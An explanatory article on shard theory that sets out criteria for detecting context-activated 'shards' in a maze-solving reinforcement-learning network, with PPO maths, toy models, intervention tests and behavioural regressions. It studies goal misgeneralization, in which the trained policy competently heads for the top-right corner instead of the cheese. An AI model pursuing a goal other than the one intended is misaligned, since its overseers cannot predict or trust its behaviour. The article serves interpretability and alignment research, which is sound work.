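# How to tell whether a trained network contains a shard: criteria and evidence

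## What a shard is, and the maze-solving network used to look for one

Shard theory is a hypothesis about where a learning agent's goals come from. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, a reward sometimes follows, and a learning rule then changes the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Shard theory holds that this training produces many separate influences on the agent's decisions, rather than a single goal of getting reward. Each influence, called a shard, switches on in the kind of situation where it helped to bring reward in the past.

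Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out the theory in a September 2022 essay, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. They wrote mainly about people. CHAI's short summary of the same title (2022) gives their definition of shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. A reinforcement event occurs when a reward signal changes the learner. In a network, the signal changes the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

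Pope and Turner's running example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby flails, some juice ends up in its mouth, and the taste of sugar triggers an inborn reward signal. The brain then strengthens the computations that were running just before, including those that moved the hand toward the pouch. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach for it. After many such episodes, the baby has a juice shard, which is a cluster of computations that steer it toward juice when juice is around and are inactive otherwise.

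Under this definition, a computation in a trained network should meet three criteria to count as a shard. It should be active in some contexts and inactive in others, it should causally influence behaviour towards some outcome, and it should result from reinforcement events in training. The same computation has to meet all three. Part of a network might respond whenever cheese is on the screen, but if no later part of the network uses that response, it meets the first criterion and fails the second. A network's random starting weights might happen to favour moving right, which would affect behaviour but fail the third criterion, because reinforcement didn't produce the preference. Researchers have also proposed more formal definitions, which the next section covers.

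In David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview that applies the idea directly to neural networks, the smallest shard is just a circuit that triggers on a particular input and outputs a fixed sequence of movements. Larger shards chain many of these together, and some might plan. Udell also explains why accidentally reinforced movements should mostly not persist. A reward strengthens any random twitches that preceded it along with the useful movements, but twitches do not reliably lead to reward, so later events weaken them about as often as they strengthen them.

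An artificial network's training code contains the rule for assigning credit for a reward to the network's computations, whereas nobody knows exactly how a brain assigns that credit.

### How a reward changes a network

A policy network takes an observation and gives a probability for each action. Write $\theta$ for all its weights together, $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action the network took there, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability it had given that action. The policy-gradient method, in the common form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from, averages over a batch of steps. The contribution of one step to the change in the weights is

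$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) defines as how much better the action is than the average action in that situation under the same policy. The last term, the gradient, has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes as that weight increases. A positive advantage therefore makes the same action more likely next time, as *PPO-CMA* (2018) explains, and a negative one makes it less likely.

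A toy example shows how this affects the computations behind an action. Suppose a network with two weights chooses between moving right and moving up. One input is 1 when the cheese is to the right and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 when the top-right corner of the maze is to the right and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score $z$, and moves right with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both weights start at 0, so the probability is 0.5. Now suppose both inputs are 1, the network moves right, and the move turns out well, with an advantage of 2. The learning rate is 0.1.

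For this network, the gradient entry for each weight is $(1-\pi)$ times that weight's input, or $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Each weight grows by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The score in that situation is now 0.2, and the probability of moving right is about 0.55.

If the cheese input had been 0, its gradient entry would also have been 0, and the cheese weight would not have changed. In this sense, an update strengthens what was active when the rewarded action happened. The new preference also depends on context, since the network still chooses evenly when both inputs are 0. But the corner weight grew exactly as much as the cheese weight, even though the reward came from the cheese. The update rule does not distinguish between cheese and corner as long as they always lie in the same direction.

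The toy case is simpler than a deep network because its two computations exist from the start and the update only strengthens them. In a deep network, the same gradient also changes the features themselves and can create new ones. There are many ways to make an action more likely, and how the change divides among them depends on the existing weights. The formula therefore guarantees that a small enough step makes the rewarded action more probable, but not that training produces a separable computation that could be called a shard.

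### The maze network

Most attempts to find a shard have used one small network, which controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained networks of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to study how learned goals go wrong. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, then examined the internals of one of them in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image.

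At each step the network receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the maze and chooses one of five actions: up, down, left, right or staying put. Each maze sits on a 25 by 25 grid, with padding around smaller mazes, and the mouse starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated mazes. In each maze, the cheese was on a randomly chosen free square within the top-right 5 by 5 region. Fourteen related networks were trained with cheese regions of other sizes.

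The network has no memory and takes a single frame as input at each step, so a researcher can place the mouse on any square and get the complete set of action probabilities from that one image. Reward affects the weights during training, but the network never receives it as an input.

The only reward comes at the end, so training needs a way to credit earlier moves. It uses a second output of the network, the critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. A discount of 0.999 per step shrinks distant rewards slightly, so cheese 50 steps away counts for about 9.5 instead of 10. A move has a positive advantage when things go better than the critic predicted. The same reward can therefore change the policy by different amounts. Late in training, when the mouse nearly always finds the cheese and the critic predicts this, the +10 produces an advantage near zero and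 hardly changes the policy.

The critic and the policy share their convolutional layers, so errors in predicting reward also change the weights there. A feature in those layers could have formed partly through reward prediction and partly through the reinforcement of actions, which somewhat complicates the third criterion.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a variant of the method above. Schulman and colleagues designed it because taking many plain policy-gradient steps on the same batch of experience often damages the policy. PPO weights each sample by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range, here 20% either way. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (2022) shows that on the first step of each batch, when the new and old policies are identical, the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the plain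 one. Langosco and colleagues list settings of three passes over each batch, split into eight pieces, which gives 24 steps. The simple formula is therefore exact for the first step and approximate for the other 23. That seems good enough for reasoning about what a reward strengthens, but tracing a particular weight back to a particular reward would require the full rule.

### What happens when the cheese moves

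After training, researchers can put the cheese anywhere. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese for a network trained with it always exactly in the corner, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The 5 by 5 network is less consistent. In some mazes the mouse goes to the cheese, in others it heads for the top right, and Mini and colleagues note a few where it reaches neither. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between heading for the cheese and heading for the top right. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

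The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. In most mazes, the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner start out together and then split at the decision square, where the mouse faces a real choice. Before that square, a mouse heading for the cheese and a mouse heading for the corner make the same moves, so we can't infer the mouse's goal from its behaviour. Mazes where one path contains the other have no decision square and are of little use for distinguishing the two goals.

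There are two candidate shards, one that steers toward cheese and one that steers toward the top-right corner. The toy calculation shows why both are plausible. In training, nearly every move that led to reward brought the mouse closer to both the cheese and the corner, so the updates would have strengthened either kind of computation. But because the cheese's position varied within the 5 by 5 region, only a computation that responds to the cheese itself could reliably earn the reward in the last few steps. When the cheese was always exactly in the corner during training, no step distinguished the two, and the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than the cheese. That result fits this explanation, but the explanation was constructed after the fact.

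The two goals are not the only possible explanation of the mouse's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that several goals could explain the behaviour of another of their agents, which was trained to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of a level. In the maze, the "corner" goal might really be a general pull up and to the right, since the mouse often stops short of the corner itself. Or a single computation might weigh up the whole picture, and the two goals might exist only in the observer's description. The split behaviour is a reason to look inside the network, where it should be possible to tell these explanations apart.

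### Why anyone wants to detect shards

The maze network is a standard case of goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently pursues a goal in new situations other than the one it was trained to learn. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability. A mouse with that failure might bump into walls in unfamiliar mazes, whereas this one still solves the mazes but sometimes goes to the wrong destination.

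They also give a formal definition. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of "devices", which are simple rules that map the current observation to an action. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being agent-like to paths that headed for the goal's old location, and 0.067 to paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the conclusion about the maze network is based on observing its behavior.

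The network was rewarded for reaching the cheese, as its designers intended, but the reward function alone was a poor guide to what it would do once the cheese moved. Testing it on more mazes like those used in training would not have revealed the problem. Mini and colleagues argue that knowing a system's internal goals would help people predict its behaviour in new situations. If the goals are also separable, an engineer might weaken one without retraining the network or changing the others. Udell hopes a worked-out theory would let developers predict which rewards produce which shards, and then choose rewards that grow the shards they want.

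### Where to look inside

The network's weights are the same for every maze, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a picture, change with the picture. A shard that switches on in certain contexts should therefore show up as a pattern in the activations. Whatever the network learned in training that produces this pattern is stored in the weights.

In an image-processing network like this one, a layer's activations form a stack of parallel grids called channels. Each channel keeps the layout of the picture, so a high number in its upper left corresponds to something in the upper left of the maze. Mini and colleagues concentrated on a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations for each picture. One cell of a channel covers roughly one and a half maze squares in each direction, so even a channel that tracked the cheese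 perfectly would show only its approximate position.

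## Attempts to turn the definition into tests

Researchers defined shards well before they had a way to find them. In December 2022, three months after Pope and Turner's essay, LawrenceC, an alignment researcher from outside their group, reviewed the programme in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* and found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. The theory also left open what form a shard's influence takes, how much weight each shard has, and how several shards combine into one action.

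LawrenceC explained how shard theory differs from two other models of agents. AI theorists often model an agent as maximizing a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Subagent models split the agent into several such maximizers. Shard theory is looser than both because a shard may be little more than a reflex that is usually inactive, but it is also stricter because every value has to come from past reinforcement. LawrenceC thought that researchers should be able to identify shards in small agents such as the ones Langosco and colleagues trained. A commenter asked how, and doubted that methods for interpreting networks were good enough yet.

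### Turner's definition of a policy with shards

In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong on 1 May 2024, Turner proposed defining a policy as having shards if it implements at least two "motivational circuits" that can activate independently. People qualify because someone can want food and want to see their parents at the same time, and both wants can affect the same plan. Turner also counted the maze network, since his group had found one direction in its activations for the cheese and another for the top-right corner. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It does not qualify because it has only one objective.

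This definition and the three criteria can give different results. The criteria apply to a single computation and require a history of reinforcement, whereas Turner's definition applies to a whole policy and doesn't depend on its history. If training gave a network a cheese-seeking reflex and nothing else that steered it, the reflex could meet all three criteria, but the policy would fail Turner's definition because it has only one motivational circuit. An engineer could also write the weights for two independent circuits by hand. That policy would satisfy Turner's definition, but neither circuit would be a shard in Pope and Turner's original sense, because no reward shaped it.

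What Turner's definition adds is a demand for separateness. He spelled out "independently" by requiring that the network represent the contexts that activate the shards compositionally. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research notes on the insides of neural networks, gives the usual mathematics for this. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the network represents several features at once by adding their directions together. For the maze network, that would look like

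$$x = g\,W_{\text{cheese}} + k\,W_{\text{corner}}$$

where $x$ is the list of activations in a layer, $W_{\text{cheese}}$ and $W_{\text{corner}}$ are fixed directions, and $g$ and $k$ are how strongly each context is present. Changing $g$ then leaves the corner part alone. The same notes warn that this definition conflates two claims, one of which is that every feature is one-dimensional. The warning matters here because a location in a maze takes at least two numbers to specify, so a computation that steers toward cheese probably can't run on a single direction that only grows or shrinks.

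Turner named two defects in the definition. First, he had not defined "motivational circuit", and on a loose reading nearly every network has some. A part that detects walls changes where the mouse goes, but few people would say that walls motivate the mouse. Second, compositional representation, taken strictly, requires the directions to be at right angles, and a layer with $d$ activations can have only $d$ such directions. Networks seem to get around that limit through superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. A definition that forbids overlap would implausibly limit the number of shards.

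A user called samshap replied that the definition could allow any two directions to overlap by up to some small amount, instead of requiring exact right angles, which makes room for many more directions. But features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. If each direction has length 1 and the cheese and corner directions overlap by 0.1, a cheese feature of strength 3 adds 0.3 to whatever a researcher reads along the corner direction. That is tolerable, but fifty other features active at strength 1, each overlapping with the corner direction by 0.1 and with the same sign, would add 5. The change therefore works when few features are active at once, which shard theory expects to be the case. It also makes independence a matter of degree, so an experimenter would need to say how much interference is too much.

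The cap hardly matters for the maze network, which has only two candidate shards, because the layer that Mini and colleagues studied can hold thousands of directions. A more serious problem is that "motivational circuit" is undefined, which samshap's repair doesn't fix.

### Two shards or one utility function

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and a user called cubefox both asked Turner the more basic question of how an agent with two shards differs from an agent with one utility function made of two terms. Such a function could give some points for eating and some for seeing one's parents, and both terms could affect the same decision.

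A toy example with invented numbers shows how hard this is to settle. A mouse stands at the decision square and heads either for the cheese or for the corner. The log-odds of choosing cheese, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of cheese divided by the probability of the corner, are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{cheese})}{P(\text{corner})} = 2g - 1$$

The gate $g$ is 1 when the cheese is near and 0 when it is far. The $-1$ is a constant pull toward the corner. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes shards in roughly this way, as circuits that activate when the current situation resembles previously rewarded ones and that compete through a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

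With the cheese near, the log-odds are 1 and the mouse goes for the cheese with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. With the cheese far away, the log-odds are $-1$ and the probability is 0.27. Holding $g$ at 0 removes the cheese influence and lowers the probability in the near case by 0.46, to 0.27. It changes nothing in the far case, where the influence was already off. The mouse still goes to distant cheese 27% of the time only because the choice rule is random, though an observer might mistake this for a weak desire.

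Another mouse could have a single utility function in which the corner is always worth 1 and the cheese is worth 2 when near and 0 when far. It picks each destination with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to that destination's utility. The probability that it picks the cheese is therefore $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.73, when the cheese is near, and $e^0/(e^0+e^1)$, or 0.27, when it is far. The two mice choose with the same probabilities in every maze, so we could not tell them apart however long we watched.

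Inspecting their internals helps less than one might hope. If the utility-function mouse computes its cheese term in a dedicated part of the network, deleting that part changes the near case by 0.46 and doesn't change the far case, as before. Both descriptions then fit the same network, and it isn't obvious that any disagreement remains.

A third mouse has no separate cheese part. It computes one number, $h$, which is $+1$ when the cheese is near and $-1$ when it is far, and uses $h$ directly as the log-odds. Setting $h$ to zero makes the probability 0.5 in both cases, a change of 0.23 in each, unlike in the shard mouse. If the researcher instead replaces $h$ with its value when the cheese is far, the probability falls by 0.46 in the near case and doesn't change in the far case, just as in the shard mouse. The result depends on what the researcher counts as removal because $h$ is equal to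 $2g-1$. As long as only one influence ever switches on and off, researchers can't tell from the data whether it is separate from the rest.

Turner's requirement of two circuits is useful here. Suppose the pull toward the corner also has a gate, so that the log-odds are $2g-k$, where $k$ is 1 when the corner pull is on and 0 when it is off.

| Cheese | Corner pull | Log-odds | Probability of cheese | The same, with the cheese influence removed |
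|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | on | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| far | on | −1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| near | off | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| far | off | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Nearby cheese adds 2 to the log-odds whether the corner pull is on or off. Independence predicts these equal shifts, whereas a network that had learned a special rule for each of the four situations could produce any four numbers. A shift of 2 with the corner pull on and 0.5 with it off would be evidence against independence. The comparison has to use log-odds, because the same shift of 2 changes the probability by 0.46 in one case and 0.38 in the other, which would wrongly suggest an interaction.

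LawrenceC gives a different toy model, in which each shard outputs one score and a single shard, sampled from the softmax of the scores, determines the agent's action. If the cheese shard's score is $2g$ and the corner shard's is $k$, this model produces the same four probabilities. So even a researcher who has settled on two shards can't tell from the final choice alone whether the mouse adds up their influence or follows one at a time.

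Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, did think that shards and utility terms differ in kind. A utility term scores an outcome, whereas a contextually activated circuit pushes the agent toward certain actions in certain states. Turner had taken his definition to mean that shards are a matter of implementation, not behaviour. Kwa disagreed because this difference can make an agent behave incoherently, and he counted incoherent behaviour as evidence too. The toy mouse could behave this way. It usually prefers the corner while the cheese is far away, but if its route to the corner passes close to the cheese, the gate opens and it turns aside. A planner that cared steadily about the corner and could foresee this would take another route.

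Kwa thinks an agent probably has separable motivations if its preferences flip with some identifiable feature of its surroundings but it otherwise behaves sensibly. This seems right, within limits. The maze network is a poor subject for the route test because its mazes have no loops, so there is never a second route. Also, a utility function that scores whole histories, including where the mouse was when it changed course, can fit any behaviour, so incoherence is evidence only against utility functions that score final outcomes.

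Kwa also thought it was premature to fix a definition. He expected researchers to form good definitions as they examined trained models, and he thought people might be able to manipulate an agent's motivations even if the network did not represent them compositionally. This is a fair reason to leave "motivational circuit" loosely defined for now, but an experimenter still has to decide in advance which result would count against the claim.

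### The three criteria as measurable claims

Each of the three criteria can become a claim of that sort once a researcher has named a candidate (such as a channel or a direction in a layer), the context that should activate it, and the outcome it should favour.

To test for context-specific activation, the researcher varies the context and measures how active the candidate is. With the maze network, one can move or delete the cheese in a picture of a maze and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The claim fails if the candidate is about as active without cheese as with it, or if it responds just as strongly in situations unrelated to cheese. The researcher has to name the context in advance, because any activation that varies is high on some set of pictures, and someone could describe that set afterwards and call it the context.

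The candidate may instead respond to something that accompanied the cheese in training, such as any object in the top-right region or a patch of the cheese's colour. Either kind of computation would look like a cheese detector on every training maze. Putting cheese elsewhere, and other objects where the cheese used to be, would distinguish these possibilities. Nobody has set a threshold for how inactive a shard must be in other contexts, and a real gate may open partially. In the toy example, a half-open gate gives log-odds of 0, so the two choices are equally likely.

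To test the causal criterion, the researcher keeps the picture fixed and changes the candidate, usually by ablation, which removes it, or by resampling, which gives it the values it takes on another picture. The researcher then measures the change in the action probabilities at the decision square and checks where the mouse ends up. The claim is refuted if the probabilities don't change, or if they change but the mouse still ends up in the same place. If deleting a channel makes the mouse less likely to move right in every maze, wherever the cheese is, then the channel affects movement to the right. An influence toward cheese should push the mouse left when the cheese is on the left. Comparing mazes in this way also helps with the missing definition of a motivational circuit, since a wall detector would fail the test unless its effect changed with the location of some destination.

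Three rival explanations need excluding here:

- The intervention may simply have damaged the network. Random changes of the same size provide a comparison, and a mouse that has lost only its interest in cheese should still navigate competently to the corner.
- It may have blinded the mouse. Deleting the network's record of where the cheese is would stop the mouse from seeking cheese, just as deleting a desire for it would. One possible check uses the critic, which also needs the cheese's position to predict reward. If the critic still responds to the cheese after the deletion and the policy doesn't, blindness is a less likely explanation. Because the two share layers, however, the maze network may not divide so neatly.
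- The intervention may work by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, examined vectors that people add to a layer's activations to change a model's behaviour. They show that, with access to a single layer, large families of different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour.

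The last of these bears on Turner's argument that the maze network has two motivational circuits because his group found two directions that steer it. Venkatesh and Kurapath worked on language models, so their result doesn't refute his argument. But the fact that a direction can be used to steer the mouse is weak evidence that the network uses that direction to steer when no one intervenes.

Traceability takes the most compute to test, because the researcher has to retrain the network. The researcher starts from the same initial weights, withholds or changes certain rewards, and measures whether the candidate still forms. The candidate fails if it was already there before training, or if it grows just as strong without the rewards that supposedly produced it. It could instead have come from the random initial weights or from the critic's training to predict reward. In a language model, it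 could also have come from predicting text, since language models learn most of what they know that way before they receive any rewards. A method that takes less compute is to save copies of the network during training and see when the candidate appears. But so much changes at once during training that the timing alone can't identify the cause.

Pope and Turner's original wording makes this harder because it describes a shard as computations downstream of "similar" reinforcement events. In the maze, every reward came from reaching the cheese, so the criterion can't distinguish a cheese-seeking computation from a corner-seeking one. It can only separate computations that reward produced from those that came from somewhere else. Sorting the events more finely might help, for example by how far the cheese was from the corner, but someone has to choose how to sort them. Drori's *Operationalizing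 the definition of a shard* instead proposes clustering the weight updates and calling each resulting direction a shard.

Each criterion is necessary, but none is sufficient alone. The same computation must pass all three, which is easy to overlook when the evidence comes from separate experiments. A researcher might find a channel that activates for cheese, a direction in another layer that steers the mouse, and a change in behaviour that follows a change in rewards. These results could come from three different computations. They could also all come from one large circuit that handles the cheese and the corner together, in which case the network would have no separate cheese shard.

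A failed candidate is much weaker evidence about the network as a whole. The researcher may have looked in the wrong layer, or the computation may be spread across many channels that each do little. Behaviour can also hide an influence that is present. If the toy mouse's pull toward the corner were 10 instead of 1, removing the cheese influence near the cheese would change the probability by about 0.0003, too little to notice in a few hundred mazes. The influence would still shift the log-odds by 2, which is another reason to measure log-odds where the network's outputs are available.

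### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has complained that shard theory is not a theory, "or even a hypothesis". He argues that, taken literally, it restates what many machine-learning researchers assume by default, that a network is a set of heuristics. He would find the idea more useful if it described how simple heuristics combine into subagents that become steadily more goal-directed, an idea he traces to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. He thinks shard theory's advocates are so keen to reject the picture of a rational maximizer that they neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards.

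Kokotajlo thought shard theory improved on both the "bag of heuristics" and the utility maximizer, but that it didn't adequately explain how simple rules develop into shards. The theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with one another, with little explanation of the steps between.

Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap, but noted that he had once written about the emergence of agents in some detail. He said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Extending the theory had also seemed less important to him when he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards at all, so he turned to experiments, including the maze work. He disagreed that the shard view restated the default. He had always taken "assume heuristics" to mean a collection of shallow statistical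 functions, whereas the shard view, as he understands it, is about interlocking heuristics that gradually build up intelligence and the order in which they form.

In a discussion of Jacy Reese Anthis's *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (2022), Turner conceded that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake, but he also offered an informal prediction about a maze agent with a component for "going right". By October 2024 he wished he had used the name "shard frame" instead, though he still thought the idea was broadly correct and hoped someone would formalize it.

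Informal predictions can still turn out wrong. A commenter objected that undefined words like "motivations" made it hard to tell whether Turner was right. Turner replied that the hypothesis was informal but that people could grade the prediction. He had expected the maze network to sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes the top-right region. He would have been wrong if the network had always pursued the same one, but it does both.

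Ngo's charge therefore seems fair against the general statement that rewards build context-dependent influences on decisions. That statement follows almost directly from the update rule, and it is hard to imagine a trained network that would refute it. But the charge seems unfair against a claim about a particular network, such as "this channel makes this mouse seek cheese when cheese is near, because of these rewards", since that claim could easily be false.

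Even so, a result that met all three criteria would leave much of his complaint unanswered. Someone who already thought of networks as sets of heuristics could accept that the maze network contains the heuristic "Go to the cheese when it is near" without changing their mind. The result would mainly be evidence against the view that the network has a single goal. To distinguish shards from ordinary heuristics, researchers would need evidence of how small influences join into larger ones and in what order, which Turner says is the distinctive part of his view. None of the three criteria requires that evidence.

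## Evidence from behaviour alone

A researcher can learn something about a network's goals without looking inside it, by varying its surroundings and recording what it does. For the maze network, the researcher tries to predict from a maze's layout whether the mouse will go to the cheese or to the corner. If the layout predicts the choice, the choice depends on context. This is partial evidence for the first criterion, but behaviour can't show which computation is responsible.

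### Predicting the choice from the maze

Mini and colleagues used the 5,239 runs, one per maze, in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They excluded mazes with the cheese inside the training region, partly because the cheese in those mazes was probably only a few steps from the decision square.

For each maze they computed eleven features. Ten are distances between five pairs of landmarks, each measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. The eleventh is the straight-line distance from the bottom-left corner of the whole grid to the cheese. They then fitted logistic regressions, which have the form

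$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

where each $x$ is a feature and each $b$ is a coefficient chosen to fit the data. A negative coefficient on a distance means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is longer. The fitting was regularized, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients that pushes unhelpful ones to zero. They fitted each model on 80% of the mazes and measured its accuracy on the other 20%.

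Someone who always predicts "reaches the cheese" will be right 71.4% of the time. The accuracies with one distance at a time were:

| Distance between | Straight line | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right 5 by 5 region | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right 5 by 5 region | 70.8% | 70.8% |

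All six distances involving the cheese beat the baseline and had negative coefficients. The other four distances did not beat the baseline, and neither did the eleventh feature, at 71.3%.

The main model uses three of the features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and both distances from the decision square to the cheese. It is right 82.4% of the time, which reduces the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. The best single feature achieves over half of this reduction on its own.

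It's hard to say how good 82.4% is, because the mouse picks its moves at random from the network's action probabilities. If its chance of reaching the cheese in some maze is 80%, even a perfect model of the network will be wrong there one time in five. Some of the remaining errors are due to chance, and with one run per maze we can't tell how many. Using the action probabilities at the decision square would avoid this problem. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics and wrote them up with Turner in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), suspected that one of the effects would be clearer in those probabilities, but getting them would have taken substantial extra work.

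### Does it matter how near the cheese looks?

The team's most theoretically interesting claim was that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters even after controlling for the number of steps. The two distances can differ because cheese just across a wall may be many steps away.

The straight-line distance to the cheese would not affect an agent that simply maximized discounted reward. The number of steps would not affect it much either, because the training discount is so slight. The network also sees the whole maze at once, so nearby cheese is no easier to see. Mini and colleagues concluded that the pursuit of cheese is "perceptually activated" by visual proximity. Shard theory gives a reason to expect this. In training, moves clearly directed at the cheese mostly happened close to it, so a cheese shard should be more active in similar situations.

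The statistical support for this is weak. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the fit. This problem is usually measured by the variance inflation factor, which for two features is $1/(1-r^2)$. Here it is about 4.7, so the variance of each coefficient estimate is nearly five times what it would be without the correlation. Grietzer treats anything above 4 as a warning. When all six predictive distances are in the model, the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right have factors above 107.

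Grietzer dealt with this by checking whether the coefficients kept their signs. Over 2,000 random splits of the data, only the three chosen features did. (The later paper prints one of these coefficients as +0.523 where the post has −0.523. The plus is probably a misprint, since the paper also states that the sign never flipped.) He also dropped the features one at a time:

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
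|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight line from cheese to top-right square | 75.9% |

Removing the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven of the roughly 1,050 mazes in the validation set. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing it did not lower accuracy. Grietzer called his evidence for this effect weak, and Turner said that in hindsight he would not have made it a headline result. The published paper's conclusion about visual proximity seems too strong, since it still appears in the main text while the caution is in an appendix.

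The evidence for the effect of steps is stronger, because the team also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became less likely to make its first move toward the cheese. The first move matters because a mouse would reach distant cheese less often even if its attraction to cheese never weakened. If it makes the right move 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes a 10-step route 82% of the time and a 40-step route only 45% of the time.

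### The cheese's distance from the corner

The strongest predictor was the cheese's distance from the top-right square. This is odd, because in all these mazes the mouse has to leave the path to the corner to get the cheese. Mini and colleagues illustrate it with two mazes. In the first, the mouse makes a four-square detour for the cheese. In the second, it won't make a two-square detour, although the cheese is nearer to it both in steps and in a straight line, but farther from the corner.

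They explain this as the cheese shard activating more strongly when the cheese is close to where it was in training. That fits the first criterion well, but the regression doesn't exclude another explanation. Cheese near the corner tends to lie above and to the right of the decision square, so a general pull up and to the right would help the mouse reach it. The cheese influence could then be equally strong everywhere, with the corner influence sometimes adding to it and sometimes opposing it. One way to check would be to shift the mouse, the cheese and the nearby walls around the image without changing their arrangement.

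The team's first regression included a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner. Its coefficient was positive, meaning that the mouse went for the cheese more often when the decision square was farther from the corner. This initially confused the team, who had expected the opposite because such mazes look less like the training mazes. Grietzer dismissed the result as a statistical artifact in a later analysis. That is probably right, since the coefficients of correlated features are unstable, but it also means that features were kept partly because they made sense to the team.

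### Predictions made in advance

Many patterns can be made to fit shard theory afterwards, so it matters what people predicted beforehand. Before the project began, Turner proposed one behavioural experiment, testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese affects behaviour after controlling for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues count the result as a success for shard-theory reasoning. The test was fair in that the discounted-reward account predicts no effect. However, they don't report the probability Turner assigned to the result, and straight-line distance made no difference in the second batch.

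The team members recorded their own predictions as they worked. After the first phase of experiments, but before publishing the results, Turner invited readers to do the same. Writing as TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), he posted a questionnaire and promised the team's answers in a later retrospective. One part lists eleven statements about the regression. Most of them state that the mouse is more likely to take the cheese when a given distance is shorter, controlling for the others. One reader's probabilities compare with the results as follows:

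| Shorter distance makes cheese more likely | Reader's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | Yes, but not needed in the second batch |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 73% | Yes |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 90% | Yes, the strongest effect |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 92% | Sign reversed |
| Decision square to top-right square, straight line | 35% | Sign reversed |

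This reader did well on everything except the fourth statement, which was partly a flaw in the question, since "controlling for the others" means little when the others are nearly the same measurement. Another reader guessed that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter and distance through the maze would not. That reader had talked to the team about its results, so the guess wasn't blind, but the reasoning didn't rely on shard theory. It was based on the fact that convolutional networks apply the same local filters everywhere. The network might respond less to distant cheese because each layer passes information only a short way. A straight-line effect would then come from the architecture and would not be evidence about what the rewards reinforced.

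The questionnaire also asked readers to divide 100% among three descriptions of the network: a single objective that it plans for, several goals that activate in different contexts, or something weirder. One reader put 80% on a single objective, another put 60% on several goals, and two others put 70% and 99% on something weirder. The answer was therefore not obvious in advance, so the team's conclusion that the network has several context-dependent goals is informative.

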